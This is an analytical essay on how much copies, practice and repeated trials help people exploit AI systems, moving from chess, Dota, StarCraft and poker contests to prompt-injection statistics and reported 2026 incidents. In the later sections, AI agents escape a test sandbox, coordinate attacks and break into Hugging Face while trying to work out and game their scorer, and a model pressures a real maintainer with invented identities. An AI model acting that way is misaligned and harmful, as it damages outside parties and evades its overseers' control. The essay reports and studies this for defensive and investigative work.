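These theorems count trials and attach no penalty to the ones that fail. Against a live opponent, a failed trial may give the defenders away. Suppose that each failure alerts the target with probability q, and that an alerted target can no longer be beaten this way. A trial succeeds with probability p, fails and alerts the target with probability (1 − p)q, and otherwise changes nothing. The defenders therefore succeed before the target is alerted with probability p / (p + (1 − p)q). When p is small, this is about

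p / (p + q).

If p is again 1/100,000 and one failure in a hundred alerts the target, the defenders have about a 0.1% chance of success, however many times they are willing to try, because the target notices after about a hundred failures on average. They would have even odds only if one failure in 100,000 alerted it. If they first search on a copy and find an exploit that works in half of all trials, their chance rises to 99%, even with the original 1% risk of detection per failure.

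### Exploits found on a surrogate

Defenders without a copy may be able to collect exploits on a surrogate and hope that one transfers. Suppose they have twenty, and each has a 5% chance of working on the real target. If these chances are independent, at least one exploit works with probability 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. If all twenty rely on the same flaw, they either all work or all fail, and the chance is only 5%. If they rely on four separate flaws, with five exploits for each, the chance is about 19%. Looking for different flaws is therefore more useful than looking for more ways to trigger one, and the KataGo team did this when it patched the early pass and searched again.

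A 5% chance that an exploit transfers at all is also different from a 5% win rate. The cyclic adversary won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero, which shared KataGo's flaw, so each new game gave it another chance to win. If the target lacks the flaw, playing again doesn't help.

The defenders also can only find out which of their twenty exploits works by trying them on the live target. If each failure has a 20% chance of alerting the target, their chance of success falls from 64% to about 21%.

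### Where the arithmetic misleads

The formula uses a single p, but in practice p varies from case to case. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that strong prompt injections got through that model's defenses 4.7% of the time in one attempt and 63% of the time within 100, where the formula predicts 99%. *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) reports success rates against OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol of 3.1% in one attempt and 20.0% within fifteen, where the formula predicts 38%.

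Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, found a likely explanation in data on math problems and on jailbreaks, which are attempts to make a model answer requests it should refuse. For each problem or request, repeated attempts succeeded about as fast as the formula predicts. The average success rate across all of them rose much more slowly, because some had a tiny p and needed a very large number of attempts.

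In an extreme case, the formula can greatly overestimate the chance of success. Suppose one target in ten has a flaw that 30% of trials trigger, and the other nine have none. A single trial against a randomly chosen target succeeds 3% of the time. With 3% as its input, the formula gives a 95% chance of success within 100 trials, but the true chance can never exceed 10%. Defenders face this problem when they don't know whether their target has a usable flaw. The 99.995% figure for a million trials on a copy holds only if the flaw exists and the pool of strategies includes one that triggers it.

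The formula also assumes blind guessing, and guided search does far better. AI4I (2026), an Italian research institute, tested leading language models and found that nearly all confirmed jailbreaks came from attackers that rewrote their prompts after each refusal. These jailbreaks usually took no more than two rewrites. Fixed templates succeeded at most 0.2% of the time in about 50,000 attempts per model.

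A developer attacking its own model can guide the search especially well. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a program that OpenAI trained to attack the AI agent in its web browser. The program drafts a hidden instruction and sends it to a simulator, which runs the agent on it and returns the agent's full reasoning and actions. The program revises the draft and tries again several times before committing to a final attack. It found attacks that led the agent through tens or even hundreds of harmful steps. OpenAI notes that outsiders can't see the agent's reasoning, which gives its own attacker an advantage. Access to a copy is therefore worth more than the extra trials alone, because feedback from each trial can improve the next one.

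If the target adapts, p changes during the attack. When successive trials have chances p₁, p₂, …, pₙ, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ). If the first trial has a 5% chance and the target learns enough from each failure to halve the next trial's chance, the chance of at least one success in twenty trials is just under 10%, compared with 64% against a fixed target. Further trials add almost nothing. OpenAI works in roughly this way. It trains new versions of the agent against attacks that succeed, and it can also imitate attacks it observes from outsiders and adjust its defenses to them.

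Adaptation can also raise p, since a change that closes one flaw may open another, as the patch against early passing did in KataGo. Defenders who only have a copy from before the change would be practicing against a program without the new flaw.

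## Human players against game programs, with and without practice

People searched for weaknesses in game programs, mostly by hand, long before anyone trained an adversary against KataGo. Some studied a copy of the program for weeks, some knew almost nothing about it beforehand, and some could play it repeatedly. Nobody designed these contests as experiments, but their recorded terms and scores allow a rough comparison of how much each kind of access helped.

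### Kasparov without a copy

In February 1996 the world chess champion Garry Kasparov played six games against Deep Blue, a chess computer built by IBM, and lost the first. *Kasparov versus Deep Blue* (Schaeffer and Plaat, 1997) reports that he then studied the program's play, found weaknesses, won three of the remaining games and drew two. Most observers thought a longer match would have increased his lead.

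IBM prepared in secret for the May 1997 rematch. Outsiders knew that it had remade the machine's chips and hired the grandmaster Joel Benjamin to improve the machine's chess knowledge. A smaller version, Deep Blue Junior, had toured the country playing exhibition games, but Kasparov had no games by the new machine to study. Wikipedia's *Deep Blue (chess computer)* records that he asked to study other games it had played and that IBM refused. He practiced on popular PC programs instead, in effect using them as surrogates.

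The surrogate misled Kasparov. He followed the usual advice for beating computers, which was to avoid early fights, play slowly and wait for the machine to make a positional mistake. He said this worked perfectly in the first game and never again. In the second he chose a closed position, one blocked by pawns, because programs had a reputation for playing these badly, but Deep Blue outplayed him. IBM's team had worked hard on the kinds of position that computers were known to handle poorly. Schaeffer and Plaat think Kasparov prepared badly because he refused to believe that Deep Blue could be much better than commercial programs. He lost the match 3½–2½. Murray Campbell, one of the machine's builders, told AI Business' *25 Years Ago Today* (2022) that Kasparov could not use the tricks that had worked in 1996.

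According to *Man vs Machine*, a page on Kasparov's website, IBM's programmers and chess experts also altered the machine between games in both matches. These alterations alone therefore can't explain why he learned from his defeat in 1996 and not in 1997.

When Kasparov demanded another match in his essay for Time, which Schaeffer and Plaat quote, he asked for the logs of ten Deep Blue games against a neutral player or another computer, with his own representative present. The logs would have given him much less access than a copy of the program, because he could have read the games but not tried out his own ideas. IBM retired Deep Blue within months.

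Lack of access only partly explains Kasparov's loss. He resigned the second game in a position that he could have drawn, missed a win in the fourth, and ruined the sixth on move seven, probably by playing two familiar moves in the wrong order. Schaeffer and Plaat believed that he had played the better chess overall. Vladimir Kramnik, his successor as champion, came to a similar view. In the foreword to Müller and Schaeffer (2018), *Man Versus Machine*, Kramnik recalls going through the 1997 games with the program Fritz on a laptop and being surprised that Fritz played better than Deep Blue had. Fritz had by then had several more years of development, so this doesn't show that the PC programs of 1997 were good surrogates for Deep Blue.

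### Kramnik with a copy

Kramnik got far better terms than Kasparov for his match against Deep Fritz, eight games in Bahrain in October 2002. The Chessprogramming wiki's *Kramnik versus Deep Fritz 2002* describes the terms as a concession after Kasparov had faced an almost unknown opponent. ChessBase, the company that sells Fritz, had to freeze the program's code several months before the match and give Kramnik that exact version. The program would run on a faster machine in Bahrain, but Kramnik could compensate in practice by giving his copy more time per move.

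These terms worried some people on the other side. Before the match, originally due in October 2001, Kasparov's chess website asked what would stop Kramnik and his assistants from finding hundreds of won games at home and repeating eight of them. Laight (2001), in *BrainsinBahrain website replies to Kasparovchess website questions*, reposted the organizers' answer on a computer chess forum. The Fritz team could steer the program into a different opening before each game, so a memorized win might work only once. The team could choose only among openings already in the program's library, plus up to ten new half-moves after each game, and could not change the part of the program that calculated moves.

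Like Kellin Pelrine later against KataGo, Kramnik therefore needed a general idea that would still work if the opening changed. Before he began preparing, he told ChessBase in *Kramnik on Advanced Chess and Fritz* (2002) that he expected the new version to be stronger and wanted to find out "in what kind of positions". Asked for the program's main weakness, he laughed and said he might reveal it after the match. Frederic Friedel, a co-founder of ChessBase, writes in *Thirty years! Happy Birthday Fritz (6)* (2021) that Kramnik spent a week in Germany practicing against the program.

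In Bahrain, Kramnik exchanged pieces early and aimed for small, lasting advantages that Fritz misjudged. He drew the first game, won the next two and drew the fourth, for a lead of 3–1. Two rest days followed. ChessBase reports that the Fritz team studied the weaknesses he had exposed and prepared the program's openings to keep the queens on the board, which leads to sharper positions where calculation matters more. The game records show that this worked. In the first three games the queens were gone by move nine, while in the last four they were still on the board at move 30 or when the game ended. Kramnik lost the fifth and sixth games and drew the last two, and the match finished 4–4.

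The rules forbade repairing the flaw, so the team had made the positions in which Fritz was weak harder to reach. An operator who controls which situations an AI gets into can therefore make an exploit harder to use without understanding or changing the model. But Kramnik's errors also contributed to the turnaround. He blundered in the fifth game. In the sixth, he gave up a knight for an attack that failed, then resigned in a position he could have defended.

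For the rematch in Bonn in November 2006, Kramnik had even more access. The match rules, in ChessPro's *Kramnik*, gave him the following:

- the final version of the program by October 1, eight weeks before the first game, with only bug fixes allowed afterward and written notice of each one
- the right to copy the exact program from the tournament machine at any stage of the match
- a view of the program's opening library during play, including how strongly it preferred each move, until it began to calculate for itself
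- a printout after every game with the program's evaluations, search depth, expected moves and thinking time

"Bug fixes" included the repair of obvious positional errors, so ChessBase had a little room to fix a flaw. According to *Thirty years! Happy Birthday Fritz (6.1)* (Friedel, 2022), Kramnik had received an earlier version many months before, and he and his assistants searched it for weaknesses. He put his chances at 40 to 50%. A win would have doubled his $500,000 fee.

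Kramnik lost to Fritz 4–2 without winning a game. In the first game he found a weakness in the program and used it. The grandmaster Yasser Seirawan, who annotated the game, thought Kramnik had correctly predicted that Fritz would not trade a strong-looking bishop for a modest knight. This led to an endgame that Seirawan considered winning for Kramnik but the program rated as equal. Kramnik then made three inaccurate pawn moves, and the position was no longer winning. In the second game he again had the better position, but he overlooked a checkmate in one move, which he could explain only as a kind of blackout.

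Kramnik scored 6 points out of 14 (43%) over the two matches. Kasparov, who had no copy, scored 2½ out of 6 (42%) in 1997, so on these numbers the copy made no visible difference.

One likely reason is that Kramnik and his assistants played training games at human speed, which allows perhaps a few hundred in several weeks, while the adversary that beat KataGo played a million. A copy helps a person see what a program tends to misjudge, but finding the rare plan that makes a program collapse takes automated search. Kramnik's advantages were also small, and he still had to convert them against an opponent that almost never miscalculated. When KataGo lost a ring of stones, by contrast, that usually decided the game.

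A player without a copy of the program had done better a decade earlier, against weaker machines. Every year from 1986 to 1997, the Aegon tournament in The Hague matched a team of people against a team of programs. David Bronstein, who had once played for the world title, lost to the computer Hitech there in 1990. Müller and Schaeffer write that he then learned what to do and what to avoid against computers, and he scored 11½ points out of 12 across 1992 and 1993. He liked to give up a pawn early. The programs counted the extra pawn, overrated their position and played too ambitiously, and he attacked their king. This worked against different programs, apparently because many of them overvalued material.

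Bronstein's method went against the standard advice to keep positions dull and closed, though he agreed that the advice was sound. It could also fail. In 1995 Zsuzsa Polgar, soon to be women's world champion, exchanged down to an endgame against the program MChess Pro and lost. The belief that computers are weak in endgames was a generalization from many other programs, and a player who relied on it was assuming that this particular program shared the weakness.

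### Dota 2 and the value of many challengers

Dota 2 is a video game in which two teams of five try to destroy each other's base. OpenAI's 2017 bot for a one-on-one version beat several professionals, including Danil "Dendi" Ishutin at The International, the game's yearly championship. OpenAI also let visitors to the event play the bot. Irpan (2019) recalls that they found all sorts of "cheese" strategies, tricks that would not work on a competent person. OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* (2017) describes one of them. The player kept luring the bot's computer-controlled soldiers into chasing him around the map, and without their support the bot eventually lost its tower.

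The professionals were much better at Dota than the visitors, but they had mostly tried to win in the normal way. There were more visitors, and they had less to lose by trying a silly idea. Irpan expected the number of players to matter more than their skill when OpenAI opened its next system to the public too.

That system, OpenAI Five, played the full team game. In April 2019 it beat OG, the reigning world champions, in two straight games. In an interview after the match, which Irpan quotes, OG's captain Johan "N0tail" Sundstein was sure that his team would win at least one game out of five, and thought it would start winning more often over ten because he expected it to learn.

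OpenAI then opened the system to anyone for just over three days. It wrote that it had known its one-on-one bot was exploitable and wanted to find out how exploitable OpenAI Five was. Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019) reports that the system won 7,215 competitive games and lost 42 in this "Arena". One team won ten games, and three others each won three in a row. Those four teams account for at least 19 (45%) of the 42 human wins.

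This clustering is too strong to be luck. If every team had the same 0.58% chance in every game, the probability that a given team would win its next ten games would be about 4 in 10^23. According to ONE Esports' *OpenAI's bots trounced humans 7215 to 42 in Dota 2*, the team with ten wins won them in a row by consistently split-pushing, which means attacking separate parts of the map to draw the defenders apart instead of meeting them in one large fight. Split-pushing is a normal tactic in Dota, unlike the adversary's strange play in Go, but one team used it to beat this opponent reliably.

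GamesBeat reports that teams with at least one win had won 24% of their games. If that figure pools all their games, those teams played about 175 in total, and teams that never won played the other 7,000 or so. The 24% overstates how good the winners' methods were, because a team that played once and won by luck counts as 100%. Skill also played a part. The first winners, Alpha Red, were professionals from Thailand, and the ten-win team may have been excellent, though OG was also excellent and lost both its games.

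Not all of the human defeats came from serious attempts. Jeffrey, in *OpenAI's Dota 2 agents display their dominance over mere mortals*, counts 3,140 games that the human side abandoned. But the Arena gave the public several advantages that Kasparov lacked. Teams could play the same system that had beaten OG without needing a copy of it, they lost only time when they were defeated, and if they found a possible weakness they could test it again immediately. A defender facing a hostile AI could rarely arrange thousands of harmless trials by unconnected groups.

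### AlphaStar and the player who won the sixth game

StarCraft II is a strategy game in which players build bases and armies and fight in real time. DeepMind's program AlphaStar beat the professional Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz 5–0 in December 2018. MaNa won a live exhibition game against AlphaStar in January 2019.

MaNa won by harassing AlphaStar's base. He flew a transport with a few strong units to the edge of the base and attacked. When AlphaStar turned its whole army around to defend, he picked the units up and withdrew, and when the army set out again, he came back. AlphaStar kept responding in the same way, so it never launched its attack while MaNa built up a force that could beat it.

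DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) reports that MaNa played a different agent in each of the six games, so the first five were not trials against the agent he exploited in the sixth. The first five opponents came from a league of agents that had trained against one another for 14 days, while the sixth was a new prototype that had trained for only seven. The earlier agents could see everything visible to their side across the whole map at once, but the prototype had to move a camera as a person does. DeepMind's internal ratings put the prototype close to the others in strength, but those ratings came from games between agents, which may not have included anything like MaNa's transport trick.

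The 5–1 record is therefore weak evidence of how much five practice games help. MaNa may have learned from them how such agents behave, or the prototype may have had a flaw that the others lacked. The sixth game is better evidence about repetition within a single game. AlphaStar's weights did not change during play, and MaNa could see within a minute whether the trick had worked, so he did not have to lose a game to test it. If an AI doesn't learn during an encounter, its opponent can test an exploit many times in that encounter, provided that each failure is survivable.

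### Libratus, repaired every night

Poker is the clearest case of a target that changed while people were searching it for weaknesses. In January 2017, four professionals played 120,000 hands of two-player no-limit Texas hold'em over 20 days against Libratus, a program from Carnegie Mellon University. They compared notes in the evenings and split $200,000 in prize money according to their results. They had some reason for confidence, because professionals had beaten the university's previous program, Claudico, two years earlier.

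Brown and Sandholm (2018), who developed Libratus, explain in *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* where the program could be weak. A player in this game can bet almost any amount, so there are far too many possibilities to work out in advance. Libratus therefore prepared its early betting for a limited set of sizes and treated any other bet like a similar one from the set. If it had prepared responses to bets of 100 and 200 chips, for example, it would respond to a bet of 150 as if it were one of those, and a professional who noticed the error could keep betting 150.

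The professionals probed with unusual bet sizes. Each night, the program's self-improver checked which of these bets they had used most and how far those were from any the program had prepared for. It then used a supercomputer to compute proper responses for the most important gaps and added them to the strategy. According to the university, it closed the top three gaps each night.

The search for weaknesses and their repair used the same data, so when the professionals tested a promising bet often enough to be sure of it, they also moved it up the list for repair. A player who had found a real weakness would have done best to save it for a few very large pots, but luck affects each hand so much that he could hardly have confirmed the weakness without using it repeatedly. The team that attacked KataGo avoided this problem by confirming its exploit on a private copy of the program.

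Libratus won by about $1.77 million in chips, or 14.7 big blinds per 100 hands (the big blind is the larger of the forced bets that start a hand), and all four professionals finished behind. It's unclear how much the overnight repairs contributed to this margin, since nobody played the same 120,000 hands against an unrepaired Libratus. The program also worked out new strategies during play in the later betting rounds, which left fewer errors to find, so it might have won comfortably without the repairs.

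### Comparing the contests

The table sets access beside results. For chess, the scores count a draw as half a point.

| Contest | Earlier practice on this target | Changes to the target | Human score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kasparov and Deep Blue, 1997 | none | altered between games | 2½ of 6 |
| Kramnik and Deep Fritz, 2002 | exact copy | openings only | 4 of 8 |
| Kramnik and Deep Fritz, 2006 | exact copy | openings and bug fixes | 2 of 6 |
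| Public and OpenAI Five, 2019 | none, but free repeat games | none reported | 42 of 7,257 |
| MaNa and AlphaStar, first five games | none | new agent each game | 0 of 5 |
| MaNa and AlphaStar, sixth game | five games against related agents | new prototype | 1 of 1 |
| Professionals and Libratus, 2017 | earlier days of the match | repaired nightly | all four lost |

The chess matches were too short to distinguish the effect of access from chance. If two equally strong players draw half their games and split the rest evenly, one of them will win a six-game match by 4–2 or more about 39% of the time, and by at least one point, Deep Blue's margin, about 77% of the time. Having a copy of the program could have helped Kramnik a good deal without clearly affecting his results over 14 games.

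The programs also kept getting stronger. Kramnik had his best access in 2006 but also his worst score, and the obvious explanation is that Fritz had improved over the previous four years. He estimated that people had no chance against the top chess programs by about 2010. Today a contest usually needs a handicap to be interesting, as in Shin Jin-seo's match against KataGo, even though players can practice on that program freely.

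Money affected what the players tried. Kramnik earned $800,000 for the drawn match in 2002, and after losing two games in a row he did not want to risk sharp play in the last two. Arena teams had no such reason for caution. A contestant protecting a lead or a fee will use a weakness only when doing so looks safe, so his score is a poor measure of how many weaknesses he found.

Comparisons within a single contest are more informative because the opponent stayed nearly the same. Kramnik won the first half of the 2002 match against Fritz 3–1 and lost the second half 1–3. Fritz's calculating code was identical in both halves, but in the second its team could choose openings with his method in mind. In the Arena, where nobody is known to have adjusted the system in response, the team that found a working method won with it ten times in a row.

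## The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents spent a weekend breaking into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Unlike the people who played Deep Blue or Libratus, Hugging Face did not know which AI it was facing. The people who examined the attack afterward had very different access to the AI behind it.

The agents belonged to OpenAI, which was testing them on ExploitGym, a collection of 898 hacking tasks. Each task gives an agent a program with a known vulnerability that the agent must exploit to retrieve a secret string called a flag. OpenAI meant to keep the agents off the internet and apart from one another. It had also switched off the safeguards that keep its public models from hacking, to measure the most the models could do.

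The agents got past both barriers. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counts about 1,200 agents that exchanged messages on an improvised board and about 700 that went on to attack Hugging Face. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work in teams. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available OpenAI model. Nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face. They were looking for hints there about how OpenAI would score their tasks.

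OpenAI dates the agents' first internet access to July 8 and the break-in to July 11 through 13. During the break-in, the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's data-processing servers, took full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on July 16. On July 19, OpenAI staff began investigating an alert about the company's network, and the next day they found stolen Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored. Hugging Face had shut the agents out a week earlier, before anyone could tell it whose they were.

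### An eviction without an exploit

Hugging Face saw only what the agents did on its own machines. It could not see their reasoning, their messages to one another or their original instructions, and it could not query them. When it published its account, it still did not know whether the intruder was a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed or an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run.

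The attack log held more than 17,000 events, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The company's staff first tried to analyze it with commercial models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because the filters could not distinguish an investigator submitting attack commands from a hacker. The staff then ran the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on their own machines and finished in hours what would usually take days. They reconstructed the timeline, listed the credentials that the intruders had touched and separated real damage from decoys. None of this analysis required finding a weakness in the AI.

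To end the intrusion, Hugging Face fixed the vulnerabilities in its data processing, rebuilt the compromised machines and replaced the stolen credentials. It also tightened the rules for what may run on its servers and set up faster alerts. These measures would have worked the same way against human intruders, since stolen credentials stop working for anyone once they are replaced. Hugging Face used AI to detect and trace the intruder, but did not use any exploit against the intruder. This fits RAND's argument that defenders can rely on limits that apply to any opponent.

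But the eviction was easier than it might have been. At about 01:30 UTC on July 12, a large share of the agents stopped at once. An analysis for Wijk and colleagues identified eleven agents as the main coordinators of the attack, and all eleven had stopped by early that day. The investigators suspect that some outside process killed the agents, but they don't know which. Activity had already fallen a long way when Hugging Face cut off the rest on July 13. The agents also had less reason to continue because they had found little about how their tasks were scored, whereas an intruder that wanted to stay might have looked for another way in.

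The transcripts, which Hugging Face didn't have, show some weaknesses in the agents that a defender might have used. After the lockout, some agents mistook the error messages for signs of maintenance or an overloaded server and decided to wait. The agents also often took orders from one another without checking them. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent that hesitated to run unauthorized code on Hugging Face's systems, then went ahead after another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. A forged order to stop might therefore have halted part of the attack. But Hugging Face didn't know about the message board, which was on a server inside OpenAI, and nobody has tested whether such an order would have worked.

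Hugging Face could not easily have practiced on a surrogate either. One of the two models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, was publicly available, so the company could have queried it if it had known which model to choose. But the public product runs the model in a different scaffold. In a test that OpenAI built after the incident, the model's tendency to compromise outside infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 in some cases when it ran with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions. Someone who studied the intruder through the public product would therefore have seen much less of this behavior.

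### Days spent on a check that did not exist

In this case the agents were the attackers, and their target was the program that would score their work. Many of them had no honest way to pass. ExploitGym estimates that 30 to 40% of the target programs can't be exploited through the intended vulnerability. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board.

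Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out from public material how to compute the flag for any task. One of them confirmed the method by retrieving the real flag from its own target and comparing it with the computed one. They did not submit the computed flags because, according to the ExploitGym paper, an agent passes only if it also obtained the flag through the intended vulnerability. The agents concluded that a model would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had taken another route.

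OpenAI's version of the scorer had no such check. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents could have earned a perfect score by submitting the flags they had computed. Instead, they warned newcomers not to look at the flags, because they believed that a single flag appearing in a transcript would disqualify an agent. From the evening of July 9 until the attack on Hugging Face began, most activity on the board was aimed at satisfying or fooling the imagined check. The attack grew out of this effort, as the agents hoped that records of other ExploitGym runs stored at Hugging Face would show them how the scorer worked.

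They had to look for such records because they got no feedback from the scorer. An agent's run ended when it submitted, so it could not see a score and try another answer. The agents tried to make up for this by pooling their attempts. Some that had little budget left, or believed themselves already disqualified, gave up their own tasks to run risky experiments for the others. Even with hundreds of agents cooperating, they never learned the one fact they needed, which a single visible score would have revealed.

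OpenAI calls this a "failed metagame", meaning that the models reasoned about how the test was scored, got it wrong and gained nothing. It says the agents studied scoring code online that differed from its internal version. Kasparov had a similar problem when he prepared for Deep Blue with PC programs, but he found out in the second game that they were poor stand-ins, while the agents had no second attempt in which to discover the difference.

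The public code was probably not the only cause. OpenAI also told the agents, in each task's instructions, that they would fail if they used any approach other than the intended one. This was the same false information, so the paper may only have made it more specific and believable.

The public material was also right about the flags, which the agents confirmed by testing on their own targets. They could not test its claim about the second check, which was wrong. Defenders who work from published documentation or an older version of an AI face the same difficulty. An inaccurate copy does less harm if they can check the important parts against the real target, even a few times.

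The agents' persistence made some sense on their own assumptions. Suppose an agent thinks there is a probability c that the second check exists. If it submits its computed flag at once, it passes with probability 1 − c. If it keeps working, it may find a way past the check, and if it doesn't, it can still submit the same flag at the end. The only downside of waiting is the extra computing time, as long as the agent eventually gets to submit. When so many agents stopped on July 12, most of them probably hadn't submitted anything.

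Hundreds of highly capable agents thus failed in the same way because of the same false belief. This comes close to an exploit, although nobody had planted the belief. But the belief didn't protect anyone. OpenAI reports that, in many cases, reasoning about the scorer led agents to keep attacking Hugging Face days after they had found the correct flag. A defender who misleads an AI can make it fail at its task and still cause it to attack someone else's servers.

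### The locked-away model

OpenAI had nearly everything that the KataGo researchers had. It held the model's weights, earlier versions from training and the test environment where the incident began. It also had the model's written reasoning before each action, which the Go researchers lacked. It was mainly missing a replica of Hugging Face's systems.

But OpenAI soon cut off access to the research model. By July 23 it had stopped all work with that family of models and locked the weights, and on July 25 it stopped all training and use of the model and its derivatives. It found one more saved version still running and shut it down on July 29. OpenAI (2026) announced that it had "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted it from research access". It told Wijk and colleagues that its own researchers could not use the model either.

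OpenAI lists the lock-up among its emergency measures and gives no separate reason for it, but caution would explain much of the decision. On July 19, agents running on a different internal model found signing keys and code that earlier agents had left behind, and used them to regain administrator access. Agents also took control of one of OpenAI's research clusters that day. Until OpenAI had rebuilt those systems, running the research model again could have led to another break-in. A thief who copied the weights would also have obtained a model with a record of successful hacking.

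Critics see no good reason to bar OpenAI's own researchers from the model permanently. OpenAI hasn't said the restriction is permanent, and its technical report allows for bringing models back case by case, with restricted networks and monitoring. Still, the critics have a point, because the danger depends on what the model can do while it runs. Researchers can give a model a saved transcript on an isolated machine and read the next action it proposes, without carrying the action out. This is much less risky than giving it tools and a network, and it would answer many of the open questions.

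METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, had asked for this kind of access. According to The Decoder, it argued that independent investigators should be able to do the following:

- run all the models involved themselves and try to reproduce the behavior in similar situations
- see complete transcripts, or the environments needed to reconstruct the incident
- interview the developer's staff

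METR wants investigators to find out whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehavior and whether the developer's planned remedies would address the cause. It accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months and that a narrower one could give the public basic facts sooner.

The OpenAI investigation was the narrower kind. Wijk and Cotra, from METR, and Greenblatt, from the safety group Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI between July 29 and August 16. They received about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' full reasoning and more than 70,000 messages and files from the board, and they spoke with nine researchers. They could query GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the model behind about 95% of the agents.

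Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that language models process, so people could not read them all. The investigators used about $400,000 worth of free computing credits to have GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, do most of the reading and analysis. Wijk and colleagues found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. They didn't catch it lying but could not rule that out.

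They corrected some of their errors once they had more records. On their first two visits they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. They first thought that "PHASEONE", a recurring word, was a stage of one of the agents' projects. On the third visit, they learned from a larger set of transcripts that it was part of an agent's name. Records were also enough for OpenAI to test its alarms. It reran its monitoring software on the old transcripts and concluded that its current system would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in.

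However, no number of transcripts can show what the agents would have done in a different situation. The agreed scope left out whether they would have caused worse harm under other circumstances and how training had produced their behavior. It would also be useful to know whether they would have stopped if the task instructions had said there was no second check. With the weights, researchers could change that line and run the model a few hundred times. GPT-5.6 Sol could stand in for the research model in such experiments because it is of similar size and took part in the attack, but it was trained differently, so the results might not hold for the research model.

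### What Anthropic learned by running its models again

The Hugging Face attack prompted Anthropic to review its own hacking tests, and on July 30 it reported three comparable incidents among 141,006 test runs. In each, Anthropic had told a Claude model that the exercise had no internet connection, but a configuration error had left one open, and the model broke into real systems. Anthropic concluded at first that the models had attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of the simulation, as the models had written in their reasoning.

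On September 9, Anthropic withdrew that explanation. Its researchers had restarted the models from chosen points in the old transcripts, with the evidence changed, to see whether they acted differently. They had also reread the reasoning more closely and examined the models' internal activity. They now concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in whatever way allowed them to continue. Anthropic conceded that it should not have relied so heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs.

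Mythos 5, one of the models in those three incidents, was also involved in a separate incident at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in late July. Failing at its assigned hacking exercise, it tried to slip malicious code into a real software project on the code-sharing site GitHub and invented false identities to pressure the volunteer who maintained the project, but the volunteer refused. Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026) reports that the model took unauthorized actions affecting real people or organizations in nine of 43 runs of that exercise. Anthropic replayed this incident too, and the table gives the main results of its replays.

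| Model and incident | What the researchers changed | What happened in the replays |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5, uploading a malicious software package | made it clearer that the setting was real | little change, until the evidence was unambiguous |
| Opus 4.7, attacking a company with the same name as its fictional target | added clues that nobody had authorized the attack | it attacked much less often |
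| Internal research model, breaking into outside accounts | replayed parts of the run | it usually kept attacking, though it had stopped in the real run |
| Mythos 5, GitHub project | added a warning to its notes before the attack | it began the attack in 13% of replays instead of 83% |
| Mythos 5, GitHub project | added proof of real victims after the attack began | it stopped in 5% of replays instead of 2% |

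A single transcript can be falsely reassuring. In the real incident, the internal research model stopped as soon as it recognized that its target was real, but the replays suggest that this was luck. An investigator could not have discovered that from the transcript alone, because replaying the incident requires a copy of the model and the ability to reset it to an earlier moment.

The early warning to Mythos 5 is the closest any of these inquiries came to an exploit. A short text cut the attack rate from 83% to 13%, which would be very useful to someone defending a software project. But Anthropic's researchers wrote the warning into the model's notes, which an outsider can't access. The warning also had to come early. Anthropic describes a kind of momentum, in which the model's notes on its progress reinforced its view that it was on the right path, and later evidence had little effect.

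Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that, in AISI's experiments, the model kept attempting attacks after being told repeatedly that its targets were real people with no part in the test. It often acknowledged that it would cause harm and continued. A warning that works in one place in a transcript may therefore fail in another, and nobody has shown that a warning posted on a real project page would stop an attack. Three other models began the GitHub attack in only 0 to 13% of Anthropic's replays, so a warning would have had far fewer attacks to prevent.

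Anthropic also built simulated versions of the incidents to test newer models. In one simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while two later models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time. The newer models acted harmfully only after correctly stating that the setting was a simulation. They might behave better or worse on the real internet, and Anthropic is cautious about applying these results there.

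### Access for outsiders since then

METR is now investigating Anthropic's four incidents as well. Anthropic found the fourth in August while collecting transcripts for METR. It happened in January and involved an early version of Opus 4.6. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude* gives the terms of METR's access. The investigators may see transcripts from outside the incident period and talk to employees, who may share confidential information with them. The first agreement runs for eight weeks and both sides can extend it. Anthropic says it intends to give METR as much time as METR considers necessary. These terms are much more generous than those at OpenAI, where METR had six days and a fixed range of dates. The announcement does not mention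 the ability to run the models, which is the first item on METR's own list.

Anthropic has published the full transcript of the incident in which Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package, so that others can build on its analysis. Most of them can read the transcript but cannot query the model, because Anthropic offers it only to approved organizations. METR published a report on November 5 about how far AI has accelerated Anthropic's research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that this report is separate from the inquiry into the hacking incidents.

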